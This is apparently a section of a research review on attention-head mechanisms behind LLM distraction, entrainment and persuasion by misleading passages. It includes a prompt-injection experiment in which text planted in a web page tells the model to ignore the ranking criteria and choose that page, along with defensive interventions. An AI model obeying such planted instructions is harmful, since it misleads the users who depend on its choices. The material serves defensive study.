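A more direct test would use invented facts that the model couldn't have learned in training. The prompt could say that the Varn archive is in Lisbon and the Varn library is in Oslo, then ask where the archive is. The experimenter would change one city at a time and patch the same heads each time. A head that copies any nearby city would carry either change to the output, while a head that reads from the relevant statement would respond mainly to changes in the archive's city. Research on entrainment heads, which favor words that have appeared in the prompt, and on decision heads, through which a persuasive passage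 changes the chosen answer, comes closer to this test.

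## Switching off the heads that repeat distracting words

Language models tend to give a higher probability to any word already in the prompt, even one unrelated to the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this tendency contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. For example, Llama-3.1-8B normally completes "Greece is located on the continent of" correctly, but putting the word "Asia" in front of the sentence makes Asia a more likely answer. Niu and colleagues searched for the attention heads responsible for this tendency and measured the effect of switching them off.

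Induction heads need a repeated pattern to continue, whereas entrainment needs only one earlier appearance of the word. The distracting text in these experiments is about something other than the subject of the question, so it doesn't contradict the answer in the model's memory. In PH3, by contrast, the prompt made a false claim about that subject.

### How much a word gains from appearing in the prompt

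Niu and colleagues built their prompts from LRE, a dataset of simple facts. They used 15 types of fact, called relations, such as the capitals of countries and the colors of fruit. Each prompt has a short context followed by a question about a different subject. For a question about the color of mangoes on the inside, the four types of context are:

- **Related:** a true statement of the same kind, such as "On the inside, bananas are white."
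- **Irrelevant:** a true statement of another kind, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- **Random:** a single random word, such as "Promotion".
- **Counterfactual:** a false statement of the same kind, such as "On the inside, bananas are green."

All four are distractors, but none is a misleading passage in the strict sense, because none supports a wrong answer about mangoes.

The researchers tested GPT-2 XL, two Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B with and without instruction tuning. In every model, the first three contexts raised the logit of the distracting word, which is the raw score that softmax turns into a probability. The average increase ranged from 1.4 to 4.9. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, where the answer margin treats the distracting word as the wrong answer:

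| Context | Change in distracting word's logit | Probability of distracting word | Change in correct word's logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | +4.08 | 0.5% → 3% | +0.75 | −7.8 → −4.5 |
| Irrelevant | +4.92 | 0.008% → 0.25% | −1.23 | −13.6 → −7.5 |
| Random | +4.01 | 0.03% → 0.35% | −1.17 | −13.5 → −8.3 |

The distracting word became roughly 6 to 30 times more likely, but on average it remained far less likely than the correct one, so entrainment is often too weak to cause an error. Related statements raised the probability of the correct answer from 39% to 47%, probably because they can clarify the question. For example, without context, the model's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". After a statement about the language of Russia, they included "Spanish".

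False statements raised the logits of distracting words more than true statements did. When the question was about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia". Niu and colleagues took this as a sign that models are especially vulnerable to misinformation.

The difference in pull between true and false statements may depend on model size. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the pull of a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while that of a true related statement fell only from 7.06 to 3.90, so the true statement had the stronger pull in the largest model. The pull of random words rose from 0.82 to 1.97. However, their example of a false statement gives a wrong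 answer to the question ("The capital of Germany is Munich"), and a larger model may simply be better at rejecting a claim that conflicts with its memory.

### Searching for the heads with learned gates

Because patching heads one at a time can miss backup heads, Niu and colleagues searched for a whole set of heads at once, separately for each relation. They used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. The search works as follows:

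1. Give every head a gate that multiplies its output by 1 (on) or 0 (off), and a learnable score that determines how likely the gate is to be off.
2. Add random noise to each score, convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, and round it to get the gate's setting.
3. Run the model on prompts with distracting text, using these settings, and calculate the loss.
4. Adjust the scores to reduce the loss. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the adjustment uses the gradient of the number before rounding.
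5. Repeat this for 500 passes through the training data, which is 80% of the total. Keep the set of heads that best combines a large effect with a small number of heads, and test it on 10% of the data that played no part in the search.

The loss has two parts:

loss = [logit(distracting word) − logit(correct word)] + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ

where N is the number of heads, rᵢ is the probability that head i is off, and λ sets the size of the penalty for switching heads off. The part in brackets is the answer margin, since a difference between two logits equals the difference between the log probabilities.

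Niu and colleagues set λ to 1, so the penalty for switching off one more head is only about 0.001, and removing a head can reduce the loss even if it barely lowers the margin. The loss also keeps falling as the margin drops below its value before the distracting text was added. The search can therefore select heads whose removal helps the correct answer for reasons unrelated to distraction.

### What happened on held-out prompts

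The search selected between 2.9% and 10.7% of the heads, depending on the relation. It selected 30 heads for the languages of countries, 36 for capitals and 110 for the makers of products.

On the held-out questions about capitals, distracting text raised the logit of the distracting word from 8.75 to 12.99. With the 36 heads off, the same text raised it only from 7.87 to 8.01, so nearly all of the entrainment disappeared. The distracting word's average rank among possible next tokens was 37.5 with the heads on and 1,289.6 with them off. The correct answer ranked first in both cases, so turning the heads off suppressed a word that wasn't the model's top prediction anyway. The dataset has only 24 facts about capitals, so the held-out prompts cover a narrow range.

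When distracting text was present, switching off the heads lowered the margin from −7.69 to −13.20. This is below the −10.76 measured without the text and with the heads on, although Niu and colleagues describe the model as returning to the values it had without the text. Switching off the heads also lowered the margin when there was no distracting text, from −10.76 to −11.62.

One example suggests that the heads do more than repeat words. The prompt states that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asks for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth with all heads on, but the two words fell to 53rd and 68th with the heads off. "Berlin" doesn't appear in the prompt, so at least some of the heads must help promote words associated with the distracting statement as well as words copied from it.

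The set of heads also varied when the researchers repeated the search. Five further searches for capitals selected between 60 and 96 heads, compared with 36 in the main experiment. Any two of these searches shared 32–55% of the heads that either selected, compared with about 3–5% expected by chance. The results are therefore partly consistent, but no single search gives a definitive list, perhaps because some heads can substitute for others.

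### The effect on other abilities

Niu and colleagues conclude that removing the heads for capitals has only a small effect on the model's other abilities. With a few examples in the prompt, accuracy on spelling correction and translation fell by at most 3 percentage points, where an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top three predictions. Average accuracy on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.3% to 55.5%, although accuracy on virology fell more, from 51.2% to 46.3%.

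The results for recalling other types of fact are harder to interpret. After removal, the reported top-three and top-ten accuracies are identical for all 15 relations, which looks like an error in the table. The model's first-choice accuracy fell from 72% to 54.5% for the countries of landmarks and from 67% to 53.5% for matching tasks to professions, but rose from 37% to 60.3% for the languages of countries. Niu and colleagues discount this measure because some questions have several good answers (apples can be red or green). Still, the effect is hard to call negligible when accuracy fell by 17.5 and 13.5 points in two relations.

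### Removing heads shared by many relations

A set of heads that works only for questions about capitals would be of little use in a system that answers all kinds of questions. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that contribute to entrainment across relations. They measured entrainment on whole sentences, as the average increase in log probability per token. For example, if the prompt says "Paris is part of France" and asks which country Tokyo is in, the score measures how much more likely the model becomes to repeat the sentence about Paris.

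They also changed the loss. One term stops having an effect once the model favors its own original answer over the sentence from the prompt, whereas the earlier search kept rewarding changes past that point. Another term penalizes changes to the model's predictions when there is no distracting text, because the earlier search didn't directly penalize side effects.

Liu and Chu ran the search for 16 relations on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each with and without instruction tuning. They called a head shared if at least 8 of the 16 searches had switched it off. The shared heads made up 2–4% of each model's heads. The table shows averages across the six models:

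| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Change in accuracy without distracting text | Change in accuracy with distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | (77.5%) | (60.7%) |
| Random heads | 2.01 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Relation-specific heads | 0.05 | −6.8 | +1.4 |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

An entrainment score of 2.02 means that each token of the distracting sentence became about 7.5 times more likely on average. Removing the shared heads reduced this factor to about 3, while removing an equal number of random heads had almost no effect.

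Removing the relation-specific heads nearly eliminated entrainment, but accuracy with distracting text rose by only 1.4 points. The distracting text had lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, so repetition can't fully explain the errors unless removing these heads also damages the model's ability to answer. Accuracy without distracting text fell by 6.8 points, which suggests that it does some damage. Removing the shared heads reduced entrainment less but improved accuracy more, because it did less harm to the model's ordinary performance.

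The averages also hide large differences between models. With the shared heads switched off, the instruction-tuned Llama reached 82.2% with distracting text, almost the same as its 82.8% without any. Gemma without instruction tuning fell from 61.5% to 7.8% when Liu and Chu added distracting text, and switching off the shared heads raised it only to 9.3%. Switching off random heads raised it slightly more, to 10.4%.

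In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) ran one search on a mixture of 19 relations instead of combining the results of separate searches. The relations included countries and capitals, objects and their parts, and animals and their categories. Each prompt put a true statement before an unfinished parallel one, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B and switched off the top 80, or about 8%.

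The score for each set of heads is the share of the harm to the answer margin that switching them off reversed, so 1 means full recovery. It includes only prompts in which the distracting statement had moved the margin by at least 0.5. The heads from the mixed search scored 1.46, those from searches on single relations averaged 1.40, and random heads scored slightly below zero. As in Niu and colleagues' results, scores above 1 mean that switching off the heads did more than cancel the distraction.

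On average, 33 of the 80 heads from the mixed search also appeared in the top 80 for a single relation, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Heads that rarely appeared in the single-relation searches had almost no effect, with a recovery score of 0.08. Relation-specific heads still worked best on their own relation, so Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds both shared and specialized heads. They found the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

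Turning off the heads found by the mixed search also caused less damage. On questions without distracting text, the original model had the right answer among its top three predictions 82.9% of the time. This rose to 84.1% with the mixed-search heads off and fell to an average of 78.5% with single-relation heads off. With the heads found for capitals off, it fell to 72.3%, and on questions about which constellation a star belongs to, it fell from 85.6% to 41.7%. This side effect is much larger than the one Niu and colleagues reported for capitals, although Zheng and Shi turned off 80 heads, while Niu and colleagues turned off 36.

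### Whether the same heads carry correct evidence

A head that copies "Tokyo" from a distracting statement may also copy "Beijing" from a passage that contains the right answer. None of the three studies of entrainment heads measured how much removing the heads hurts performance when the prompt contains such a passage. Niu and colleagues tested factual recall, arithmetic, spelling, translation and exam questions. Liu and Chu removed heads only with no context or with a true statement about another subject. Zheng and Shi acknowledge that their results don't cover cases where the context helps the model.

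Zheng and Shi ran one test that comes close, using 272 prompts from which the model had to learn an artificial mapping, sometimes with made-up labels. Switching off the mixed-search heads left first-choice accuracy unchanged at 31.6% but reduced top-ten accuracy from 66.9% to 61.0%, with the largest loss on made-up labels. The model can't recall these labels from training, so they test its use of the prompt better than a question about a well-known capital does. The drop in top-ten accuracy was modest, but the original model also did poorly on the task.

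Removing other copying heads can harm a model much more. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) identifies heads that copy whole words as concepts. Removing just 11 of them reduced accuracy on held-out copying examples to 0.16 in two OLMo models, while removing random heads had almost no effect. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing heads that help the model identify the relevant context lowered its accuracy far more than zeroing random heads. These may not be the heads responsible for entrainment, but both results show that models need some of their copying and context-reading heads to use a prompt correctly.

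In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of irrelevant context with those of context that states the answer. Their interventions on copying heads didn't reliably remove the harm from irrelevant text while preserving the benefit of helpful text. In five models, they then replaced the outputs of all middle-layer heads at the answer position with those from a run without context. This restored 41–90% of the support for the correct answer that irrelevant text had removed, but it also removed 45–87% of the support that helpful text had added. These results show that an effective defense against distraction can also block good evidence. They don't measure how much good evidence would be lost by removing only the entrainment heads, because the intervention covered many more heads than the entrainment studies did.

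### Why switching off a head is a crude test

Switching off a head may barely change the margin if the head carries strong but opposing influences from two passages, as the earlier worked example showed. If the margin does change, the result doesn't show which part of the prompt was responsible. Blocking the head's attention to the distracting sentence is a narrower test, because the head can still attend to everything else.

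A head can do harm without copying the wrong word. Kukreja and colleagues identified heads they called intrusion heads, which attend to irrelevant text and give less support to the correct answer than they would without it. Most of the lost support came from weaker contributions from the question, not from anything the heads copied from the irrelevant text. Zeroing such a head also removes its remaining useful contribution. When the researchers instead blocked only the attention to the added text, in about ten heads per model, they recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks, with a limited loss of the benefit from helpful text.

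Zeroing usually also affects every position in the prompt, so it can change how the model processes the question before it starts to answer. And because a head may never output zero on its own, later layers may be affected by the unusual value as well as by the missing information. Zheng and Shi tried a gentler intervention on 100 prompts, replacing the mixed-search heads' outputs at the answer position with those from a run without the distracting statement. This reversed 60% of the harm, compared with 146% for zeroing in their main experiment. The heads therefore do contribute to the distraction, but part of the larger effect may come from what else zeroing removes.

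## How a persuasive false passage redirects attention

The entrainment studies used distracting text about another subject. In the 2026 study *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues used passages that are misleading in the strict sense, because they argue for a specific wrong answer. They tried to trace the whole route from the words of the passage to the answer, and tested each step by changing something inside the model.

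### The questions and the answers that flipped

The main test set, NQ2, has 489 factual questions with four lettered options each. The model first gets the question alone, and a later message gives the options and asks for a single letter. That message opens with a neutral sentence, "I don't have a preferred answer here," in the clean version and with a passage arguing for one of the wrong options in the persuasive version. For example, when the answer is Ferdinand Magellan, one passage praises Christopher Columbus as a skilled navigator and cites his journals. Each question has nine persuasive passages, of which three appeal to logic, three to credibility and three to emotion. Both versions instruct the model to put factual accuracy above agreeing with the user.

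The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-4B. Without a persuasive passage, the models answered 48–66% of the questions correctly. Of the questions each model had answered correctly, it got 34% (Gemma) to 63% (OLMo) wrong when a passage was added, usually choosing the option the passage supported.

For the patching experiments, Sun and colleagues started with the 131 questions that all four models answered correctly without a passage, which gave 1,179 question-passage pairs. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which the passage changed the model's answer to the intended wrong option. The model's choice also had to lead the other options by at least 0.10 in probability, both before and after the change. This left 277 pairs for Llama, 142 for Gemma, 483 for OLMo and 373 for Qwen.

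### The restoration score

The clean run is the donor. The researchers run the persuasive prompt, replace one head's output at the last position with its output from the clean run, and measure how much the probability of the correct option recovers:

restoration score = average of [P(correct option) with the head restored − P(correct option) without restoring it]

This is activation patching in the denoising direction. In Llama, restoring head 17.24 raised the probability of the correct option by an average of 47.3 percentage points, and no other head raised it by more than 12.0. Sun and colleagues call the heads with the largest effects decision heads. They found one in each model except Qwen, which has two:

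| Model | Decision head | Score, whole output restored | Score, only attention restored | Score of the best other head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.24 | 47.3 | 42.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.11 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 12.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 18.19 | 36.4 | 27.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.31 | 36.1 | 28.2 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.29 | 28.4 | 19.9 | 21.9 |

Restoring the two Qwen heads together gave a score of 79.7, well above the sum of their separate scores (about 64), so scores can't simply be added across heads.

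Decision heads seem to copy a choice that is already present in the text of the options. They attend mainly to the newline that ends each option, and the vector at that position already identifies the option. Most of the variation in a decision head's output lies in three dimensions, where the outputs form four clusters, one for each letter. In Llama, restoring only those three dimensions gave a score of 50.4, compared with −0.4 for restoring the rest of the head's output.

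### Restoring the attention but not the values

To test whether the passage changes where the decision head attends or the values it copies, Sun and colleagues restored the head's clean-run attention to the list of options but kept all the values from the persuasive run. This achieved 70–89% of the effect of restoring the whole output, as the table shows, so in these prompts the passage works mostly by changing which option the head attends to. The values mattered more in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, so the relative importance of attention and values depends on the task.

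In a stricter version of this test, the researchers rescaled the copied weights to keep the total attention on the options at its level in the persuasive run. Otherwise, moving attention from the passage to the options might have helped the model even if the preference between options stayed the same. They also rewrote the passages to describe the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling Herodotus "the Father of History". Restoring only the attention still produced 77–92% of the full effect, and the same heads had the largest scores.

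The rewritten passages were less persuasive, producing wrong answers 21–39% of the time, compared with 34–63% for the originals. Naming the wrong answer helps persuade the model, but the decision heads don't depend on finding a matching name.

### One number that controls the choice

To explain why the attention moves, the researchers approximated the decision head's attention scores with a much simpler formula. Leaving out a correction for position, the score for position j is

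score(j) ≈ (u_q · r_q) × c × (u_k · r_j)

where r_q is the residual stream at the last position, r_j is the residual stream at position j, and c is a positive constant. The vectors u_q and u_k each pick out one direction in the residual stream. The researchers fitted them to reproduce the head's real attention scores, not to predict the answer.

Only the last factor, u_k · r_j, differs between options. Sun and colleagues call it the option-routing feature. If it is largest at the newline after "Christopher Columbus", the head attends most to that option and copies it. The first factor was positive in every prompt they checked, so it makes attention more or less concentrated on the top option without changing the order of the options. The formula is a good but incomplete approximation of the real head, matching 75–80% of its three most-attended tokens on held-out NQ2 prompts.

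To test whether the feature controls the choice, they removed its direction from the head's keys at every position, then added a large amount of it back at one option's newline. They targeted each of the four options in turn, so the model would choose the targeted option 25% of the time if the intervention had no effect. Llama chose it 55.7% of the time, Gemma 75.9%, OLMo 87.7% and Qwen 89.5%. Using a random direction, or changing the values instead of the keys, left the rate at about 25%.

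These figures come from adding eight standard deviations of the feature, which is far more than it normally varies. The experiment shows that the feature can steer the choice, but not that persuasive passages change the feature enough to do so.

### From the passage to the options

That requires comparing prompts in which the passage supports a particular option with prompts in which it doesn't. Sun and colleagues had Llama-3-70B replace the name of the wrong answer in each passage with a generic phrase, so that "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". The names in the answer options stayed the same. The researchers accepted a replacement only if the model then answered correctly, and they found an acceptable replacement in 75% of cases.

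They then patched the attention output at the option tokens, one layer at a time, in both directions between the two versions. Only a few middle layers had a large effect, generally several layers before the decision head. Patching those layers also changed how much the routing feature differed between the correct and wrong options. When they held the decision heads' attention fixed during the patch, much of the effect on the answer disappeared. Copying only the changed attention into an untouched run reproduced much of that effect.

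Finally, they selected eight earlier heads in each model and patched all eight together at the option tokens. The table gives the share of the difference in P(correct option) between the two versions that the patch accounted for:

| Model | Named passage's outputs put into the generic run | Generic passage's outputs put into the named run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12% | 63% |
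| OLMo-2-7B | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 26% |

The results for Llama and OLMo fit the proposed route well. In Gemma, the eight heads did much more to undo the persuasion than to cause it, so other heads must also help the passage change the answer. In Qwen, most of the effect remained unexplained in both directions.

It is also unclear what these heads read. The selected heads sent an average of 39.7% of their attention from the text of the wrong option to the passage. The name of the wrong answer received 28.6% of that, or about 11% of the total. The name makes up only 5.5% of the passage, so it received more attention than its length would predict. From the newlines, which the decision heads read, the selected heads sent 22.2% of their attention to the passage and only about 2.5% to the name.

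Sun and colleagues acknowledge that influential heads also read other parts of the prompt. They considered only heads that sent at least 10% of their attention to the passage, so other heads may affect the answer similarly while reading the passage less. The patches also replace a head's entire output, so they can't distinguish between information the head took from the name and information it took from elsewhere. The claim that early heads read the key words is plausible but has weaker support than the claim about the decision heads.

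### Choosing between manipulated web pages

In a second task, the model chose the best of four web pages for a search query. The researchers added text to one page telling the model to ignore the ranking criteria and choose that page. The system message had warned the model not to follow instructions inside the pages. The added text changed the choice in 59% of 998 cases for Llama, 43% for OLMo and 31% for both Gemma and Qwen.

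This task has no correct answer, so the restoration score measures how far the patch moves the model back toward the page it chose without the added text. Head 17.24 again ranked first in Llama, scoring 32.2 against 12.2 for the next head. In Gemma, head 29.11 came second with 27.6, behind another head with 32.6. In Llama, restoring only the attention worked nearly as well as restoring the whole output, but here the copied attention covered the web pages as well as the list of options.

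This task is closer to retrieval than NQ2 is, because the misleading text is inside one of several documents. But the text is a command and makes no false claim about the subject of the search. A model that ignores the command could still rely on a false statement in a retrieved page.

### The same heads respond to good evidence

Sun and colleagues also tested prompts in which the model should change its answer. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, pairs a context too vague to answer a question with a longer one that settles it. For 500 such pairs per model, they copied one head's output from the run with the longer context into the run with the vague one. In Llama, copying head 17.24 produced the largest average gain in probability and changed the answer from "unknown" to the correct person in 44.6% of cases. In Gemma, copying head 29.11 made the same change in 47.4% of cases.

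The effect was smaller in Qwen, where the top head changed the answer in only 6.0% of cases. That head still roughly halved the difference between the logits of the correct answer and "unknown", from −22.8 to −11.5, but the initial gap was so large that "unknown" kept the higher logit.

Decision heads therefore carry the influence of both good and bad evidence, like the context heads in PH3, so switching them off would have the same drawback.

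### Correcting the keys

Instead of switching the heads off, Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to their keys. For a token with vector h, the decision head's key becomes

W_K h + B(Aᵀh)

where W_K h is the original key. The matrix Aᵀ extracts just two numbers from h, and B turns them into an adjustment to the key. The correction affects only the decision head's attention at the last position, and the rest of the model stays the same. On NQ2, training rewarded attention to the correct option and penalized attention to the one the passage supported. The researchers trained a separate correction for the web pages. These are the results on held-out questions:

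| Model | Accuracy with a persuasive passage | Same answer without a passage | Manipulated page chosen | Same page chosen without manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.7% → 75.1% | 95.2% | 83.7% → 36.6% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.6% → 79.9% | 95.7% | 51.6% → 22.9% | 82.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.8% → 90.1% | 96.4% | 47.1% → 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4% → 75.1% | 95.2% | 51.6% → 19.6% | 79.1% |

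On NQ2, the correction helped a good deal and changed only 4–5% of the answers the model gave without a passage. Reversing the correction's sign made the models easier to persuade, and Llama's accuracy fell to 22.2%. A correction trained on two kinds of appeal also raised accuracy on the third kind, by 8.5 to 45.2 points depending on the model and the appeal.

The correction had a much larger side effect on web pages, where the corrected models chose a different page 18–32% of the time even without manipulation. Training also penalized choosing the manipulated page even when the model had originally preferred it, so the correction may teach a model to avoid promoted pages regardless of their quality. The NQ2 tests leave a similar question open because their passages argue for wrong options. A correction that makes the model less responsive to arguments in general could score well on these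 tests and still harm its use of gold passages.

### Selecting only the flipped answers

Between 12% and 41% of the candidate pairs passed the filters for patching, depending on the model. Keeping only pairs in which the passage flipped the answer makes sense if the aim is to explain successful persuasion, because there must be a change to undo. But the restoration score of 47.3 for head 17.24 then describes only those pairs, not the average influence of all the passages through that head. For example, the sample excludes a passage that lowers the probability of the correct option from 0.95 to 0.85 without changing the model's answer, and undoing that passage's whole effect would raise the probability by only 10 points.

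Using probabilities adds to the problem. The same change in the logits has a large effect on the probability when two options are close and almost none when one is far ahead, as the BBQ result for Qwen shows. Gemma's decision head moved the correct option's logit by 11.8 and Llama's by 3.1, a much larger difference than their restoration scores suggest. The answer margin would allow a fairer comparison and could include passages that failed to mislead a model.

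The test of the key correction partly avoids this problem because it used all nine passages for each held-out question, whether or not they had flipped the answer. The improvement in that test suggests that the decision heads matter beyond the selected cases, but it doesn't show how much each passage moved the answer through them.

### Whether the route depends on lettered options

The route may be specific to multiple-choice prompts, because they give the model a list of answers to select from. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studied how Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B handle such prompts, using simple classifiers trained on the residual stream. At the newline after an option, the classifiers could often detect whether that option was correct. After the last option, they could identify the selected option's position in the list, but they could read its letter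 only later, close to where the model answers. The models seem to pick an option first and look up its letter afterwards.

This fits a decision head that reads newlines, but it also shows that much of the process depends on the layout. Earlier research found variation even among multiple-choice prompts. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) reports that the heads that select options usually read the end-of-line token, but the label may serve the same purpose in some models. Other heads attend to the letters, and *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that their behavior doesn't fully carry over to labels other than A, B, C and D.

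Sun and colleagues leave open whether the same circuit operates when the model writes a free answer. One finding hints that part of it does. Basu and colleagues also singled out head 17.24 in Llama-3-8B in their study of extractive question answering, because it attended cleanly to the answer inside the passage. If the two papers number the heads the same way, this head attends to the options when the prompt lists them and to the passage when it doesn't. In a free answer, it might then attend directly to the false claim.

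### A rival route through the last token

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, locate the misleading signal at the last position instead of at the options. They used science questions with four options and a one-sentence opinion from the user, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They too kept only the questions on which the opinion had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

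Researchers compared two ways of changing which letter the model answered with. One prompt included a wrong opinion from the user, and the other had no opinion but swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one. They then took activations from a run on the original question and patched them into the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching began to undo the effect of the opinion at around layer 12, but began to undo the effect of the letter swap only at layer 17. Information about the opinion had therefore reached the last position several layers before the model retrieved its answer.

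Chen and colleagues traced the early signal to what they call opinion heads. Switching off a small set of them removed most of Llama's agreement with wrong opinions and barely affected its accuracy on questions without an opinion. The signal was spread over more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer, so this pathway doesn't depend on lettered options.

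They also criticize Sun and colleagues for tracing the early part of the route only to a band of layers, without identifying individual heads or confirming that those heads carry the persuasive signal. The joint patches of eight heads address part of this criticism, but much of it still applies because the results for Gemma and Qwen are mixed.

Both accounts may be right. An opinion written to the last position would change the decision head's query, while the routing feature changes the keys at the options. Sun and colleagues' formula can't represent the first change, because it lets the query only strengthen or weaken an existing preference. Copying the attention pattern can't separate the two changes, because both affect the pattern. Restoring only the query of head 17.24 from the clean run, and then only its keys, would show how much each contributes. Their contributions may differ between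 a paragraph of argument and a one-sentence opinion.

Which early heads were strongest depended on the kind of pressure. When the user expressed doubt ("Are you sure?") without proposing another answer, only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as before. Some of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer instead of promoting a new one.

### Why the misleading passage can be missing from the attention map

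The options in NQ2 come after the passage, so their tokens can attend to it in the early layers. By the time the decision head operates, the passage has already changed the option tokens' vectors, and the head only has to compare those vectors.

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) measured how much models rely on this step when the passage is useful. They tested 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage before the options and 54.5% with it after them, although the last position could attend to the whole prompt in both cases. When they kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. The block may have caused some damage of its own, since accuracy was lower than with the passage last, but the models clearly relied on the options attending to the passage.

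A heatmap of a decision head may therefore not highlight the text that caused the error. As an invented example, suppose that in the clean run the head gives a weight of 0.60 to the newline after "Ferdinand Magellan", 0.10 to the one after "Christopher Columbus" and 0.05 to the neutral opening sentence. When the persuasive passage replaces that sentence, the weights become 0.15, 0.55 and 0.05. The map correctly shows that the head has switched to Columbus, but the passage that caused the switch has a weight of only 0.05. Someone reading the map would probably conclude that the passage had hardly any influence.

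Attention maps do sometimes point to the cause. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that the heads that best predicted whether a model would give in to a user paid more attention to the user's words of disagreement just before the model answered again. The paper treats this only as a diagnostic correlation. A map of attention from the last position can't distinguish a passage the model ignored from one that had already influenced the answer through the answer options, whether the passage is gold or misleading.

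## Cutting attention links to distractors

Cutting attention links, also called attention knockout, can test for indirect influence that an attention map misses. The result depends heavily on which links the experimenter cuts.

### Positions and layers

A knockout specifies the query positions that lose access, the key positions they can no longer read, and the layers in which the block applies. In symbols,

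sᵢⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ = −∞ for every i in Q, j in K and l in L

where sᵢⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ is the score that position i gives position j in layer l. The experimenter can also limit the block to particular heads.

Suppose a prompt reads "The Varn archive is in Lisbon. The Varn library is in Oslo. Where is the Varn archive?" and the model answers Oslo. Suppose also that the wrong city travels in two steps. In layer 12, the last word of the question reads "Oslo" from the second sentence, and in layer 20, the answer position reads the last word of the question. Knockouts of the second sentence would then give different results:

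- Blocking only the answer position, in every layer, changes nothing, because neither step uses that link.
- Blocking all later text in layers 0 to 8 changes nothing, because the question can still read the sentence in layer 12.
- Blocking all later text in layers 10 to 15 removes the error.
- Blocking all later text in layers 16 to 25 changes nothing, because the last word of the question already carries "Oslo".

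Cutting more links makes it less likely that a route from the distractor stays open, but it also makes it harder to tell which link mattered. Cutting many links may also harm the model for reasons unrelated to the distractor.

### Distractor images and the text after them

The clearest comparison of narrow and wide cuts comes from work on images. A vision-language model converts each image into a run of tokens, usually placed before the question, so distractor images occupy the same part of the prompt as retrieved passages. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used 9,052 multiple-choice questions on topics including size, counting and spatial relations. For each question, one image held the answer. For most, they screened the other images to exclude any that could support an answer.

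They asked each question several times, rotating the options, and counted it as correct only if the model was right every time. With five distractors, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 70.7% to 51.4%. The model could identify the relevant image at least 81% of the time on every benchmark. Average accuracy, a more lenient measure, fell by 13.1 points, and naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of them. Solid black images of the same size lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, so most of the harm came from what the distractors showed, not from the longer prompt.

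Huynh and colleagues then cut links while the model read the prompt. They measured repairs on 2,323 questions that the distractors had turned from right to wrong, and damage on 4,118 questions that the model answered correctly with or without distractors. The damage rate matters because a mask that disrupts the model may repair some answers while ruining many others. The table shows repairs for different bands of the model's 28 layers, numbered from 0, and damage for the middle band:

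| Links cut | Repaired, layers 0–8 | Repaired, layers 9–17 | Repaired, layers 18–27 | Repaired, all layers | Broken, layers 9–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position to distractors | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| All text after the images to distractors | 19% | 47% | 7% | 57% | 5% |
| Every other position to distractors | 34% | 56% | 7% | 76% | 5% |
| Each image to everything before it | 29% | 10% | 3% | 12% | 57% |

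The first three masks are nested because the text after the images includes the answer position, and "every other position" includes both that text and the relevant image.

In layers 9 to 17, blocking attention to the distractors from the answer position alone repaired about 70 answers and broke about 80. Blocking it from all the text after the images repaired about 1,090 and broke about 200. Most of the distraction that the researchers could undo in these layers therefore reached the answer through the text after the images, without the answer position having to attend to the distractors directly.

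The attention weights fit this account. The answer position gave more than 90% of its attention to text, and its average attention to images rose only from 3.6% to 5.1% when five distractors were added. The question and option tokens gave 10–15% of their attention to images, but with five distractors, only 23–39% of that went to the relevant image. The answer position's attention to the question peaked in layer 14, in the middle of the range of layers where the cut worked best.

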